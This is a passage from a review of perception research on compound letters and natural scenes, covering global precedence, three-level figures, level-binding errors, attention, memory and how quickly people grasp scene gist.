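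Kinchla and Wolfe concluded that vision processes forms of some intermediate size first, and then both larger and smaller ones. They tentatively put the best size for a letter at about 2 degrees. Navon and Joel Norman replied that the large figures had put the global level at a disadvantage. People see most sharply where they are looking, and in a compound letter some small letters lie near that point while much of the large letter's outline lies further out. Navon and Norman made large C's and O's out of small ones, so that all the small letters lay around the edge of the figure, and found a global advantage at both 2 degrees and 17.25 degrees. Lamb and Robertson later found that the size at which the advantage switches depends on which other sizes people see in the same experiment, so the switch is not a fixed limit of the eye.

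Lamb and Robertson found in 1988 that a figure's position itself affects the global advantage. They showed sixteen people compound letters at the left, centre or right of a screen, in an unpredictable order. People had a global advantage at the sides, but no reliable advantage in the centre. When all the figures appeared in the centre, so that people knew where to look, they responded faster to the small letters than to the large one. Interference also changed, slowing responses to the large letter more. A third experiment with an eye tracker confirmed that eye movements had not caused the difference between the centre and the sides. In his own third experiment, Navon had placed the figures away from the centre and in unpredictable positions, conditions that favour the large letter.

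Lamb and Robertson also showed small letters by themselves, and people identified these about as quickly at the sides as in the centre. Position affected the small letters only when they were in a compound figure, so poor vision for fine detail at the sides does not seem to explain the effect. Knowing the position in advance helped people identify small letters whether or not they were in a compound figure. Lamb and Robertson suggest that this knowledge lets people concentrate their attention on a smaller area.

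The number and spacing of the small letters also matter. Maryanne Martin kept the size of the large letter constant and varied how many small letters formed it. People responded faster to the large letter when the small ones were dense, and to the small ones when they were sparse. But a large letter made of only a few small ones is also a poor example of its shape. Kimchi reports that in her comparison task, patterns with few elements sometimes produced a global advantage and patterns with many did not, depending on whether the two levels required the same answer. She doubts that number or spacing has a consistent effect independent of the figure's shape and the task's demands.

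James Hoffman found that distorting the small letters made people faster with the large letter, and that distorting the large letter made them faster with the small ones. James Pomerantz and others have therefore suggested that people respond faster to whichever level is easier to make out. Kimchi thinks this is too simple, because several experiments found signs of a global advantage even though people were equally fast at the two levels under baseline conditions. If the large letter is still easier to make out after an experimenter has equalized everything else, that may be what a theory of precedence predicts.

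Exposure time affects interference more clearly than it affects speed. Paquet and Merikle showed compound letters for 10, 40 or 100 ms. At 10 ms, the large letter interfered with the small ones but not the reverse. At the longer exposures, each level interfered with the other, although people still identified the large letter faster. Other experimenters found one-way interference at longer exposures, so the exposure at which interference becomes mutual must also depend on the task.

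In *What does the nature of the stimuli tell us*, Poirel, Pineau and Mellet (2008) compared figures built from meaningful shapes with figures built from meaningless ones. People responded faster to the global level in both cases, but the global level interfered with the local one only when the shapes had meaning.

Kimchi concludes from her review that, other things being equal, people usually do respond faster to the global level, as long as they can see both levels well. But these conditions are fairly narrow, and people often look at things under different ones. For example, someone who walks a few paces closer to a compound letter on a wall may lose the global advantage.

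### Four explanations

According to the first explanation, global precedence, the visual system works out large-scale structure before small-scale structure. One piece of evidence comes from an experiment by Hughes and colleagues, in which the size of the advantage changed with the brightness of the figures. Brightness should affect early vision more than the choice of which key to press. Paquet and Merikle also found that people categorized the large shape of a figure they were not attending to, whether they were responding to the large shape or the small shapes of the attended figure.

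Relative size may explain much of this early benefit. Navon and Norman compared compound figures with a single character the size of one local element. People responded faster to the large shape than to the single character, but about equally fast to the small elements and the single character. This suggests that people respond faster to the large shape because of its size, and that being part of it doesn't slow responses to the small elements.

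The second explanation is based on spatial frequency, which measures how closely spaced the light and dark areas of an image are. Low frequencies carry the broad shapes that remain in a blurred photograph, and high frequencies carry fine detail. People generally respond faster to low frequencies, and the large letter depends on lower frequencies than the small letters do. Shulman and colleagues tested this connection using adaptation, in which looking at a pattern for a while makes a person less sensitive to its frequency. The adapting frequency that most affected the global task was lower than the one that most affected the local task.

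This explanation would attribute the advantage to coarse and fine detail, so the visual system would not need to represent wholes and parts. It cannot be complete, because Kinchla and Wolfe's students responded more slowly to the large shape when the compound letter was enlarged. Enlarging the letter lowers the frequencies that carry that shape, which should make responses faster if the explanation is right.

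Attention is the third possible explanation. Hoffman found no global advantage when people had to divide their attention between the two levels, although Navon and Norman found one under similar conditions. Lawrence Ward found that people identified a letter faster if they had just responded to the same level of the previous figure, which suggests that they were already prepared for that level. This explanation may overlap with the one based on spatial frequency. Shulman and Wilson found that people detected low frequencies more easily while attending to the global level and high frequencies while attending to the local level, so people may choose a level partly by tuning themselves to coarse or fine detail.

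The fourth explanation places the advantage after perception, in decisions and responses. Miller proposed that information about both levels reaches the decision stage at the same rate, and that people then give priority to the global information. Boer and Keuss found that accuracy in people's fastest answers began to rise at about the same time for both levels. In one form of this explanation, response competition, the large H prompts one key while the small S's prompt another, and people lose time resolving the conflict.

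Response competition could account for the 76 ms of extra interference in Navon's third experiment, but not easily for the 111 ms advantage, which comes from trials where the other level was a rectangle that didn't correspond to either key. Miller's broader proposal could still account for the advantage if people are slower to use local information even when nothing competes with it. Kimchi adds that an effect found at the response stage may not have begun there, because a letter that the visual system identifies earlier has more time to interfere.

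The advantage and the interference probably have different causes. Poirel and colleagues attribute the advantage to sensory mechanisms and the interference to the automatic identification of meaningful shapes. Lamb and Robertson also found that the two do not always vary together. When all their figures appeared in the centre, people's speed advantage for small letters was larger for S than for H, but conflict between the levels slowed them only for H. If speed alone determined interference, the larger advantage should have produced more interference. A single mechanism that only made the large letter available first would not explain these results.

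### Small letters as shapes and as texture

All four explanations assume that people treat the small letters as shapes. But Kimchi and Stephen Palmer's earlier work suggested that people tend to see many small elements as texture. They tested this with response times in *Separability and Integrality of Global and Local Levels of Hierarchical Patterns* (1985).

They used a method that the psychologist Wendell Garner had developed to find out whether people can attend to one property of a thing and ignore another. People can do this with form and colour, which Garner called separable. They cannot fully do it with the height and width of a rectangle, which he called integral. Twelve people sorted patterns by their overall form (square or rectangle) or by their texture (checkerboard or stripes) under three conditions:

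- Only the property they were sorting by changed from one pattern to the next.
- Both properties changed together, so that either one gave away the answer.
- The two properties changed independently, so that one was a distraction.

With patterns of three to seven elements, people responded 12 ms faster when the properties changed together and 20 ms slower when the properties changed independently, so they could not ignore one level while judging the other. With patterns of 15 to 85 elements, neither kind of change in form and texture reliably affected reaction times, and the same was true of form and colour.

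Kimchi and Palmer then showed the same patterns to another twelve people, but asked about the shape of the elements instead of the texture. The results for few elements hardly changed: people were 9 ms faster when the properties changed together and 16 ms slower when they changed independently. With many elements, independent changes now slowed people by 19 ms, but changing the properties together still didn't help. These effects are small for responses that took about 400 ms, so Kimchi and Palmer repeated the experiments with new patterns of 4 and 16 elements. When people sorted the patterns with few elements by form or texture, independent changes slowed them again, by 21 ms, but changing the properties together helped in only one of the two possible pairings. Form and texture were again separable when there were many elements.

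Given these results, part of the global advantage in Navon's experiments may come from the extra work of picking a shape out of a texture, which has little to do with the small letters being lower in a hierarchy. In the second experiment, most people guessed that the figures were made of dots or blocks, so they were describing a texture. The third experiment forced people to treat the small letters as shapes.

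Texture also complicates the claim that global structure comes first. People can separate regions of different texture very quickly, using properties of the small elements such as the slant of their lines. The visual system must therefore extract some of these properties early, even if it has not yet identified any of the elements. A person could recognize the large H before any of the small letters even though their visual system had already processed some features of the small letters.

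### How the two levels develop over time

Response times to a finished display give only indirect evidence about the order of processing. In *Uniform Connectedness and Grouping in the Perceptual Organization of Hierarchical Patterns* (1998), Kimchi used primed matching to follow the percept as it forms. In this method, also used in the Hebrew-letter experiment described earlier, people compare two patterns faster when the patterns resemble an earlier one, the prime. Kimchi varied how long the prime stayed on the screen, from 40 to 690 ms, to estimate which of its features the visual system had represented at each point.

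For example, the prime might be a large square made of small circles. One test pair could then be two large squares made of small squares, which share the prime's overall shape, and another could be two large diamonds made of small circles, which share its elements. If a brief prime helps with the first pair but only a longer one helps with the second, the visual system has probably represented the large shape before the elements.

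Kimchi found that for patterns with many small elements, the large shape and the texture were available first, and the individual elements emerged later. When the patterns had few, relatively large elements, the elements were available first, along with a weaker representation of the large shape that grew stronger with time. The later step required focused attention in both cases, whether it was picking out single elements from a dense pattern or grouping a few elements into a large shape.

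A search task produced results consistent with this. As Kimchi describes it, people looked for a diamond among squares, where the diamond was either the overall shape of one pattern or the small elements it was made of. When the patterns had many elements, people found a large diamond quickly however many patterns surrounded it, but were slow to find a pattern made of small diamonds. When the patterns had few elements, people found the small diamonds faster than the large one.

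The solid black elements of the 1998 patterns might have been more conspicuous than the large shapes. Kimchi (2000), in *The perceptual organization of visual objects*, therefore used a prime of four thin outline circles arranged in a square. If people had perceived the large shape first, this prime should have sped up their matching of two squares made of small squares. It slowed them down, by 28 ms when the circles were close together and 22 ms when they were further apart, and the slowing was already present after a 40 ms prime. The mismatch in the elements apparently mattered more than the match in overall shape. People matched the other pair, diamonds made of circles, no faster or slower than after a prime of random dots. Kimchi thinks the help from the matching circles and the harm from the mismatched large shape cancelled out, so she infers that some representation of the large shape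 was also present early.

A whole made of only four parts can also dominate those parts. In the same study, Kimchi used a prime of four right-angled corners arranged into a square with gaps in its sides. It sped up the matching of other squares by about 20 ms, even though those squares were made of straight lines rather than corners. It slowed the matching of crosses made of the same corners by 45 to 50 ms, again after as little as 40 ms. Kimchi attributes the dominance of the whole here, and of the parts when they were circles, to the parts themselves. A circle is closed, whereas a corner is open and lines up with its neighbours to enclose a space.

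This contrast matters because nesting requires parts that are themselves wholes. A circle is closer to being such a part than a corner is, and when there were only a few circles, people represented them before the square they formed. So we should not expect a strong global advantage from every nested figure, and the lack of one is not evidence against nesting.

The time course also suggests that the fastest responses to an H made of S's provide little evidence about nesting. When the large shape first becomes available, the visual system may have represented only a form and its texture. If the percept ever includes the S's as letters within the H, it probably does so later and with the help of attention. Primed matching cannot show that the percept includes them this way, because a prime could help with the large shape and the elements in turn without the viewer representing the shape as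 made of the elements.

### Why speed does not show containment

Response times to compound letters show that people can identify a large letter without first identifying the small letters that make it up. This is evidence against any theory that says people must recognize a figure's elements before they can recognize the figure. It is weaker evidence against the idea that perception builds wholes from parts, because the parts of a large H are its uprights and crossbar, and Navon's experiments did not test whether people perceive those before the H.

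The levels also affect each other in these experiments. A large letter can slow the naming of small ones that a person is trying to attend to, and when there are few elements, people cannot fully ignore either level. This interference shows that two things are hard to separate, but they need not be a whole and its part. Garner's own example of properties that people cannot keep apart was the height and width of a rectangle, neither of which contains the other.

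The H contains the S's, but we cannot infer the direction of containment from the direction of a global advantage. In Kinchla and Wolfe's study, students responded 110 ms faster to the large letter than to the small ones when the figure was about 5 degrees, but 100 ms slower when it was 22 degrees. The large letter consisted of small letters at both sizes, and there is no reason to think that the students saw the small ones as containing the large one in the bigger figure. We cannot infer containment from the direction of interference either, since it reversed in Lamb and Robertson's study when people knew where the figure would appear.

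The best hint of a relation between the levels is Lamb and Robertson's finding that position affected how people processed small letters in a compound figure but not small letters alone. However, the same number of S's scattered at random might have had the same effect, which the experiment didn't test. Even if only an H-shaped arrangement had the effect, that would show a connection between the S's and the H, but not that people see the H as made of S's. Testing whether each S is also a whole with parts of its own requires a figure with a third level, such as a large letter made of medium letters that are themselves made of small ones.

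## Displays with three or more levels

A large H could be made of medium-sized S's, each made of small E's. To show that people perceive nested wholes in such a figure, an experiment has to establish that they perceive each S, the middle level, both as a whole and as part of the H. Most experiments with three-level figures provide evidence for only one of the two.

### Interference between neighbouring levels

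*Beyond the Forest and the Trees* (Rijpkema, van Aalderen and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment with three-level letters. When people attended to the smallest letters, the middle letters interfered with their responses, but the large letter did not. If perception runs from global to local, as Navon proposed, one might expect the large letter to interfere more than the middle ones.

The large letter did interfere in Navon's two-level figures, perhaps because it was the next level up from the small letters and not because it was the whole figure. That would make sense if people represent a hierarchy in which each level is linked to its neighbours. To name a small letter in a three-level figure, a viewer would have to separate it from the middle letter it helps to form, but the large letter would be one step further away.

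Rijpkema and colleagues argue instead that processing may run from global to local only within a limited window of spatial attention. When someone attends to tiny letters, that window is small and may have room for a middle letter but not for the large one. A fragment of an H is just a bar, so it gives no reason to press the key for "H". On this account, the large letter has no effect because it is too big for the window, regardless of its place in the hierarchy.

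How quickly people identify each level does not explain the interference between levels. *The forest, the trees, and the leaves across adulthood* (Bouhassoun, Poirel and colleagues, 2022) reports that in an identification task run by Rijpkema's group, people identified the large letter fastest, then the middle letters, then the small ones. If the letter identified first always interfered most, the large letter should have had the biggest effect on the small ones, but it did not.

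The ranking of the levels by speed also varies between tasks. Kinchla and Wolfe had suggested that vision starts with forms of an intermediate size, which in a three-level figure could be the middle level. Greaney and MacRae asked people to look for a target letter that could appear at any of the three levels. The results did not fit processing from the top down, from the bottom up or from the middle out. Greaney and MacRae concluded that processing depends on how easy the letters are to tell apart at each level. The middle level therefore has no fixed place in the order of processing, and neither do the two levels of an ordinary compound letter.

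### Finding the middle level

Visual search gives better evidence that people perceive the middle level as a whole. In a search task, people look for a target among other items, called distractors. Psychologists call the search efficient if each extra distractor adds almost nothing to the response time, which means people can find the target without examining the items one by one.

*You can detect the trees as well as the forest* (Krakowski, Borst and colleagues, 2015) used large shapes made of medium shapes, which were made of small shapes. People found targets efficiently at the global and intermediate levels, but not at the local level. Further experiments ruled out the size of the target elements and the spacing between levels as explanations.

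Bouhassoun and colleagues repeated the task with 26 younger and 24 older adults. The target was a square, and every other shape in the display was a circle. A middle-level target, for example, was a large circle made of medium squares made of small circles. People saw one, two, four or six of these figures at once and pressed a key to say whether there was a square at any level. The younger adults' results were:

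| Level of the square | Mean response time | Added time per distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 683 ms | 2 ms |
| Middle | 658 ms | 1 ms |
| Small | 945 ms | 66 ms |

Each person had only about four trials for each combination of level and number of distractors, so the individual estimates are rough, but the gap between 1 or 2 ms and 66 ms is too large to be explained by that imprecision. Older adults were slower overall but showed the same pattern, with similar performance at the large and middle levels and much slower performance at the small level.

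People found the middle-level squares quickly even though the squares consisted entirely of small circles. The visual system must therefore have grouped the circles into medium-sized shapes, or at least registered something square about their arrangement, such as straight rows, across the whole display before the person had examined each figure. In the two-level search task described earlier, people were slow to find the small elements that made up a larger shape when there were many of them. Here, the elements that made up the large shape were as easy to find as the large shape, and only the elements below them were hard to find.

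Krakowski and colleagues conclude that the lowest level is at a disadvantage in search, while all the levels above it are on equal terms. This undermines the common description of two-level results as a global advantage, since they could equally reflect a disadvantage for whichever level is lowest. Distinguishing these explanations requires a third level, and the search results favour a disadvantage for the lowest level.

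However, finding a medium-sized square does not require seeing it as a piece of the large circle. People might find medium squares just as quickly if they were scattered at random. The search results are therefore evidence that people see the middle level as a whole with its own shape, but not that they also see it as part of a larger whole.

### Moving attention through the levels

Yeari and Goldsmith (2011), in *Organizational and Spatial Dynamics of Attentional Focusing in Hierarchically Structured Objects*, come closer to testing the other role. They asked how attention gets from a whole to a small part of it, such as from a laid table to a piece of cake on a plate that sits on a platter. Attention could jump straight to the cake. It could narrow gradually, like a zoom lens, and take longer if the table is bigger. Or it could pass through the platter and then the plate, and take longer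 the more levels there are.

Yeari and Goldsmith compared these possibilities using a large H or S made of small H's or S's. In the two-level figures, the small letters made up the large letter directly, with gaps between them. In the three-level figures, the small letters formed rectangles, and 13 or 17 rectangles formed the large letter. The figures were about 8.5 or 13 degrees tall, but the small letters were always the same size.

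Sixteen students identified a large letter and the small letters that formed it, one after the other, in an order they knew beforehand. Each trial began with a large 8 made of small 8's, so that the students could attend to the correct level before they knew which letters would appear. After a second, parts of the 8's faded to leave the letters. The total time for both answers should include the time taken to shift attention between the levels.

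The students took 48 ms longer with three levels (1,113 ms) than with two (1,065 ms), and 16 ms longer with the larger figures than with the smaller ones. Both effects were about the same whether attention moved from the large letter to the small ones or from the small ones to the large. Yeari and Goldsmith concluded that attention passes through the levels of an object and also takes longer to make a bigger change in size.

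An extra level might slow people down for other reasons. The letters might have been harder to recognize in the three-level figures, but a preliminary test in which people identified only one level found almost no such difference. The rectangles might also have been distracting, or might have slowed any response to something small. Two further experiments tested these possibilities:

| Task | Two levels | Three levels | Difference |
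|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the large letter and the small letters | 1,065 ms | 1,113 ms | 48 ms |
| Identify the large letter, then a single red letter within it | 996 ms | 1,020 ms | 24 ms |
| Identify the large letter, then report whether there is a red letter | 870 ms | 876 ms | 6 ms |
| Identify the large letter and a small letter detached from it | 943 ms | 955 ms | 12 ms |

In the second experiment, one small letter turned red, and twenty students either identified it or pressed a key if they noticed it. People can notice a patch of red while their attention is spread over the whole figure, so the students did not need to focus on the letter to notice it. As expected, the extra level made no reliable difference when they only had to notice the letter, but it slowed them when they had to identify it.

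In the third experiment, the small letter was in the empty space inside the large one, not part of it. Sixteen students had to change the size of the attended region about as much as before, but without crossing the rectangles. The extra level now slowed them by only 12 ms, a delay that Yeari and Goldsmith attribute to distraction. The difference between 48 ms and 12 ms was statistically significant.

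This is the best evidence so far that a middle level affects how people get from a whole to its smallest parts, but it has some weaknesses. The small elements were next to each other in the three-level figures and spaced apart in the two-level ones. Closely packed neighbours can make a letter harder to recognize, which may account for some of the 24 ms delay in the second experiment. In that experiment, the extra level slowed people only when the large letter was an S. Participants never had to report the rectangles, so the delay is the only evidence that they represented them.

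### Knowing which letter is at which level

In these experiments, people could respond quickly or slowly without making many mistakes. Mistakes can provide different evidence, because a system that represents levels and letters separately should sometimes assign a letter to the wrong level. Hübner and Volberg (2005) tested this prediction with two-level letters in *The Integration of Object Levels and Their Content*.

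According to Hübner and Volberg's integration hypothesis, the visual system first registers letters without their levels, then matches each letter to its level in a step called level binding. A person whose processing stopped before that step could know that the figure contained an H and an S without knowing which was the large one. Hübner and Volberg were arguing against what they call the standard view, that separate channels process the global and local levels. On that view, anyone who has identified a letter also knows its level, because the letter came through the channel for that level.

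In the first experiment, sixteen students saw compound letters made from two of the letters A, S, H and E. A cue indicated which level to report. The figure then appeared for 24 ms to the left or right of centre, and a mask followed after a short interval. The students answered without time pressure. If they were sure they had seen only the letter at the other level, they were supposed to guess one of the remaining letters.

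There are two ways to be wrong in this task. A person can report the letter from the other level, or one of the two letters that were not in the figure. The standard view sets a limit on the first kind of error:

1. A person who identifies the letter at the cued level answers correctly.
2. A person who identifies neither letter has to guess. Three of the four letters are wrong, and only one of those is at the other level, so a third of the errors should be wrong-level errors.
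3. A person who identifies only the letter at the other level also knows its level, and so rules it out. This makes wrong-level errors even rarer.

At most a third of all errors should therefore be wrong-level errors. Given how many mistakes the students made, they should have reported the wrong level's letter on at most 13% of trials and an absent letter on at least 26%. They actually reported the wrong level's letter on 22% of trials and an absent letter on 16%. So they often knew which letters were in the figure but not which level each was on.

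Students might instead have misread the cue and attended to the wrong level. Hübner and Volberg calculated that this would have to happen on 21% of trials to explain the errors, while their earlier study with similar cues suggested a rate of about 4%. They also tested the idea in a second experiment by varying the interval between the figure and the mask. A longer interval would help someone attending to the wrong level identify the wrong letter, so wrong-level errors should have risen by about 4 percentage points, but they fell by 10 points.

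In the third experiment, students reported both letters, so they could get both right but in the wrong order. With the longest interval, they swapped the letters on 4.5% of trials. On 1.4%, they gave the other level's letter for the cued level and a letter that wasn't in the display for the other level. Swaps were more than three times as common as this other error. If people always bound each letter to its level, they would make either error only by blind guessing, and swaps should be half as common as the other error. Swaps are the clearest sign of failed binding, since a person who swaps the letters has usually identified both.

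Hübner and Volberg expected binding to become more reliable as the interval grew, but their model showed no general improvement. They suggest that the mask may destroy the result of binding even after 200 ms. On their account, the errors occur when people fail to bind a letter to its level and then guess. They do not claim that people saw the wrong figure, such as an S made of H's when the display showed an H made of S's.

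Differences between the two halves of the brain provide some further support for a separate binding step. Students made more wrong-level errors when reporting the small letters if the figure was on the left, which sends it first to the right hemisphere, and when reporting the large letter if it was on the right. The side made no difference when a neutral symbol replaced the letter at the other level, so that people had nothing to bind. Kruse and Hübner (2012) put a compound letter on each side at once and again concluded that the hemispheres differ in binding, not identification.

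These findings show that experimenters can measure level binding, and that it can fail even when identification succeeds. But people could pass the test without representing the S's as what the H is made of.

Using the same method with three-level figures could reveal more about how people store the levels. If they store an independent size label for each letter, they might confuse any two levels whose sizes are hard to tell apart. If they store each letter's place in a chain of parts and wholes, they should mostly confuse neighbouring levels, even when all three sizes are equally easy to tell apart.

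### A hierarchy or a window of attention

Rijpkema and colleagues describe the window as a region of space, so its size would be measured in degrees of visual angle. It could instead be measured in levels, covering two neighbouring levels at a time whatever their size. This second version fits the results well. In the interference experiment, people attended to the lowest level, so the window would have covered the bottom two. In the search task, people spread their attention over several figures, so it would have covered the top two.

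The two versions have different consequences for nesting. A window measured in degrees needs no hierarchy, because it admits whatever is small enough. But a system can select two neighbouring levels only if it represents, in some form, which levels are neighbours. If the second version is right, the window presupposes a represented hierarchy and limits how much of it a person can use at once.

Some evidence supports a window measured in degrees. Larger figures slowed Yeari and Goldsmith's students slightly. Mills (2016), in *Global/local processing in incidental perception of hierarchical structure*, showed people a large arrow made of small arrows before a target that appeared to one side. The arrows did not predict the target's location, and people did not need to process them. The breadth of people's attention still affected the large arrow's advantage, although this also depended on how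 conspicuous the arrows were.

However, size alone does not explain the other results. Krakowski and colleagues ruled it out as the reason the lowest level was hard to find. If attention worked only like a zoom lens, it should take the same time to narrow from a large H to a small S with or without rectangles in between, but the rectangles slowed people by 48 ms. Making the whole figure 50% taller slowed them by only 16 ms. On balance, the evidence suggests that the visual system keeps track of levels and also has to adjust the size of the region it attends to.

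This still does not establish that people represent each rectangle as a part of the letter. Yeari and Goldsmith suggest that attention might narrow gradually and stop at any object along the way. It would then stop at the rectangles because they are medium-sized objects around the small letters, whether or not the viewer has registered that they make up the H. An experimenter could test this by drawing a rectangle around the detached small letter. If that slowed people as much as the rectangles in the figure did, enclosure by an object would be enough to explain the slowing, without any relation of part to whole.

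The interference result needs a similar test. An experimenter could keep the large and small letters at their original sizes and remove the middle level, so that the small letters made up the large one directly. If the large letter then interfered, its size could not have prevented interference in the original display.

### Holding the levels together in motion and memory

If people can attend to only two levels at a time, they may experience an S as part of the H at one moment and as made of E's at the next. They would then never experience the S in both roles at once, as nesting requires, unless something linked the levels. Motion and memory are two possible links.

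Motion can be nested in a way that letters cannot, because a part can move relative to a whole that is itself moving. When someone walks down the aisle of a moving train, an observer on the platform sees a person walking inside a train, although the person's path past the platform is the sum of the two motions. In *Hierarchical Structure Is Employed by Humans During Visual Motion Perception*, Bill and colleagues (2020) used displays of moving dots in which each dot's velocity was the sum of several motions, some shared with other dots. People tracked chosen dots better when the dots' motions were related, and a computational analysis indicated that they were using those relations. A second experiment, in which people predicted where dots would go, supported the same conclusion.

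To track dots in nested motion, people have to combine information about shared and individual motion, so both must be available at once. That makes nested motion a better test than asking people to name one level at a time. But a tracker that stored only how strongly the velocities of each pair of dots were correlated could get much the same benefit without representing dots as parts of groups, or groups as parts of larger ones. Asking people to describe the motion, or to adjust the shared motion while leaving the individual motions alone, would test whether they see it as nested.

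The levels of a figure do not always move so independently. In a 1995 study of apparent motion (the impression of movement between still images), Terry Palmer and colleagues found that people saw movement between compound figures with the same small elements. When the researchers removed the cues that simple motion detectors use, neither level had priority. They suggest that matches between small elements constrain how people match the large figures, so that both levels seem to move the same way. This would connect the part and the whole through a shared motion rather than by nesting one motion in another.

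Memory could hold levels together after attention has moved on. In *Structured Representations in Visual Cognition*, Nie (2017) argues that visual working memory, which keeps a few things in mind for a few seconds, is organized hierarchically and favours the global level by default, though the demands of a task can change this. In one set of experiments, people searching for compound letters found large targets faster than small ones, and distractors slowed the search for large targets less. The effect of one trial on the next, which Nie treats as a kind of short-term memory, was also biased towards the global level.

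Nie points out that ordinary compound figures are poor tools for measuring memory. When a large triangle changes into a large square, researchers can tell only whether people noticed the change, not how precisely they remembered the shape. Nie therefore devised figures that can change by small degrees at either level.

A preference for the large shape is compatible with a hierarchy in memory but doesn't require one, because a person could store the large and small shapes as separate items and remember the large one better. A stricter test would be whether people can tell a remembered H made of S's from an S made of H's, which requires level binding, or remembering which letter was at which level. With a third level, the experimenter could exchange the middle letters with those above or below them and test whether people who notice one exchange also notice the other on the same trial. If they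 did so reliably without knowing which exchange to expect, they would have kept in mind how the middle letters related to both the level above and the level below at the same time.

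## Natural scenes: gist, objects and their arrangement

People sometimes confuse the levels of a compound figure because an experimenter can put any letter at any level. In a real scene, different levels contain different kinds of things. A kitchen has a cooking area, the cooking area has a stove with a pot on it, and the stove has knobs. Someone who recognizes both the kitchen and a knob doesn't need a separate step to tell which is larger.

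Scenes are also closer to what Metzinger had in mind, since one of his examples of a whole was a landscape with objects in it. Some parts of a scene, such as the knobs on a stove, have separate roles in the whole, unlike the S's that make up a large H. A pot is in a kitchen but isn't part of it in the way a knob is part of a stove, because the kitchen is complete without the pot. A person could experience one of these relations without the other.

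The drawback of natural scenes is that people already know which objects tend to appear in them. They can infer a kitchen from a glimpse of a stove, or a stove from recognizing the kitchen. When one level of a scene affects how people perceive another, the effect may come from this knowledge rather than from seeing one thing inside another.

### Recognizing a place without its objects

Psychologists use "gist" to mean what a person takes in from a scene at first glance, such as that it is a beach or a busy street. They have not agreed on what gist includes. In *What do we perceive in a glance of a real-world scene?*, Fei-Fei, Iyer and colleagues (2007) list several candidates, including an inventory of objects, their positions, the layout of the space and the overall meaning. *Attention in natural scenes* (2013) points out that if gist is defined as whatever a glance provides, it is circular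 to say that people perceive gist quickly.

Aude Oliva and Antonio Torralba proposed a more definite account, which Loschky and Larson (2010) describe as the dominant theory of how people recognize gist. On this account, the visual system can recognize a place without identifying anything in it. *The time-course of real-world scene perception* (2022) describes the process in three steps:

1. The visual system measures how much contrast the image contains at each orientation and at each scale, from coarse to fine.
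2. From these measurements it estimates properties of the whole space, such as how open, how deep or how easy to move through it is. Beaches and open countryside, for example, have more strong horizontal edges, while forests and city centres have more vertical ones.
3. It infers the kind of place from these global properties.

The measurements in the first step can be very crude. *Explaining the Timing of Natural Scene Understanding with a Computational Model* (Sofer, Crouzet and Serre, 2015) used a version with 32 filters (eight orientations at four scales) and averaged each filter's output within each cell of a 4 × 4 grid. This reduces a photograph to 512 numbers, which are hardly enough to pick out a single tree but often enough to tell a forest from a beach.

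If people recognize a forest this way, they first perceive a whole without parts. Similarly, when people look at a dense compound figure, they first perceive the large shape and a texture, but not yet the small letters.

### How long a glance has to last

Greene and Oliva (2009), in *The Briefest of Glances*, measured how long a photograph has to stay on the screen before people can classify it. Seven tasks tested global properties, such as openness, naturalness and navigability, and seven tested basic categories, such as forest, lake and mountain. The exposure people needed to answer 75% correctly ranged from 19 to 67 ms across the tasks, and performance stopped improving at about 100 ms.

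People needed significantly less exposure for the global properties than for the categories. Reger, Vrabie and colleagues (2025), in *Actions at a glance*, summarize the thresholds as roughly 30 to 40 ms for global properties and 30 to 70 ms for categories, so the ranges overlap. Greene and Oliva concluded that at an early moment in vision, a person can classify a scene as a large space, or as navigable, but not yet as a mountain or a lake.

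This order runs from general to specific rather than from wholes to parts, since a mountain landscape is a kind of natural scene, not a part of one. "Natural" and "mountain" describe the same whole more and less generally, so even a firm order between them would not establish when people perceive the rocks and trees on the mountain.

The order is not firm. "Forest", a basic category, had a lower threshold than most of the global properties. Sofer and colleagues trained a computer classifier on the 512 numbers and used it to estimate how easy each of the fourteen tasks was. People needed less exposure for the tasks estimated to be easier (a correlation of −0.57).

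They then used the classifier to choose photographs that should reverse the usual advantage. Two groups of twelve people each saw a different set. With the first set, people were better at telling man-made scenes from natural ones than at telling forests from other natural scenes (a sensitivity of 2.31 against 1.44, where 0 is chance). With the second set, they were better at picking out the forests (2.28 against 1.85). Since only the pictures differed, the visual system does not seem to need to finish a general classification before starting a specific one.

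The brain can also keep processing a picture after it disappears, so exposure time is not the same as processing time. *The Time Course of Natural Scene Processing Revisited*, a preliminary 2012 report with ten participants, used Greene and Oliva's photographs and found that global judgements took more processing time than basic-category judgements, even if they needed less exposure.

When people describe briefly shown photographs in their own words, they can need a longer exposure to identify the place than the action or objects. Reger and colleagues showed thirty people seventy photographs of everyday actions, such as a man making pottery in a workshop, for between 33 and 500 ms. Other people then judged whether the descriptions were correct. Descriptions reached half of their eventual accuracy at 61 ms for actions, 68 ms for objects and 84 ms for places. The researchers had predicted that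 places would come first. Strict scoring can't explain the result, because even "inside" counted as a correct place. But every photograph had a person at its centre, and bodies attract attention, so the order might be different for landscapes.

*Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category* (2012) used eye movements instead of descriptions and also found that people detected an object, an animal, before the category of the scene. So global precedence, at least in the sense of recognizing the place before the objects in it, is not a general rule for scenes.

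### Objects in the wrong setting

If people perceive a place and its objects together, each should affect how well they recognize the other. Stephen Palmer reported in 1975 that people identified an object more accurately after seeing a scene it belonged in than after seeing one it didn't. In 1982, Irving Biederman and colleagues named an object, flashed a scene for 150 ms and asked whether the object had been in it. People did better when the object suited the scene.

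Davenport (2005), in *Context in Object and Scene Perception*, describes an important objection to the 1982 result. People were more likely to report seeing a sofa in a living room scene, even when there was none. Biederman's group had averaged these false alarms over suitable and unsuitable scenes, which made people look more sensitive in suitable scenes than they were. Hollingworth and Henderson repeated the experiment and found that the advantage disappeared when they counted false alarms separately for each kind of scene. They concluded that people identify objects independently of the setting.

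Davenport and Mary Potter avoided the problem by not naming any object in advance. They pasted one object into each of 28 colour photographs, so that a zebra, for example, stood either on an African plain or in a living room. Each picture appeared once, for 80 ms, followed by a mask, and people typed what they had seen. Separate groups of twelve named the object or the setting, and a further group saw objects and settings alone. The percentages correct were:

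| | In a matching picture | In a clashing picture | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object | 82% | 68% | 91% |
| Naming the setting | 70% | 54% | 68% |

A mismatch between object and setting lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points for objects and 16 points for settings. Simple guessing doesn't explain the drop. Someone guessing from the living room would have typed "sofa" when the picture showed a zebra, but this happened only once in 168 trials.

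It is less clear that people saw the matching objects any better. Davenport and Potter suggest that people may need less visual information to identify an object when it fits its surroundings. A striped blur on a plain is probably a zebra, and a person who typed "zebra" after seeing only the blur would get the same credit as one who had seen the animal clearly. People also named isolated objects more accurately than objects in matching settings, but the comparison isn't quite fair because an object has a clearer outline on a white background.

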